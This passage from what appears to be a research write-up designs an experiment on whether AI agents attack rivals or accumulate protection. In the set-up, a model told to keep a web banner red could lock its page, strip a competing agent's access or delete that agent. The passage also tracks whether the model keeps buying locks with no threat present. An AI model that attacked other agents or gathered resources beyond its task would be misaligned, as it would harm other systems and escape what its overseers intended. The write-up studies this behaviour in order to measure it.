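| Chupilkin | No | No, a lone attack paid best | Yes |
| Payne, declining power | Its leading position | No | Yes |

An experiment with all three features could use an ordinary task. Suppose a model has to keep the banner on one web page red for the next 500 steps. The banner is already red, and the model's score depends only on keeping it red. A second agent on the same server is assigned to turn other pages blue, and it gains access to a few more pages every hour. The model has the usual tools of a website administrator, so it can lock its own page, check it regularly, write to the other agent, remove that agent's access or delete the agent. The instructions do not mention rivals or attacks.

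The experimenters would then change one thing at a time:

- **The danger.** In half of the runs, the second agent can never gain access to the model's page. A model with a security motive should leave it alone in those runs.
- **The goal.** Some models only have to turn the banner red once. They should lose interest in the other agent as soon as they have done so.
- **The period.** If the second agent needs 200 steps to reach the page, a model whose task ends after 100 has nothing to fear from it.
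- **The lock.** A reliable lock should make attacks rarer, as the test for striking first predicts.
- **Repair.** A model that can turn the banner red again, and loses only a little for each lapse, should mind the other agent much less.

The experimenters would need about 140 runs of each version, rather than six, to have an 80% chance of telling an attack rate of 5% from one of 15% at the usual level of statistical significance. They should also repeat the experiment in several wordings and languages. If the attack rate changed with the wording but stayed the same whether or not the second agent could reach the page, role-play would be the better explanation.

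The same set-up could show when the model stops adding protection. The experimenters could let it buy extra locks, or control of neighbouring pages, at a price that falls during the run, and count how many it buys. They would need some runs with no second agent, because a model like the one that ended up 10,984 above its target might keep buying locks with no one to keep out.
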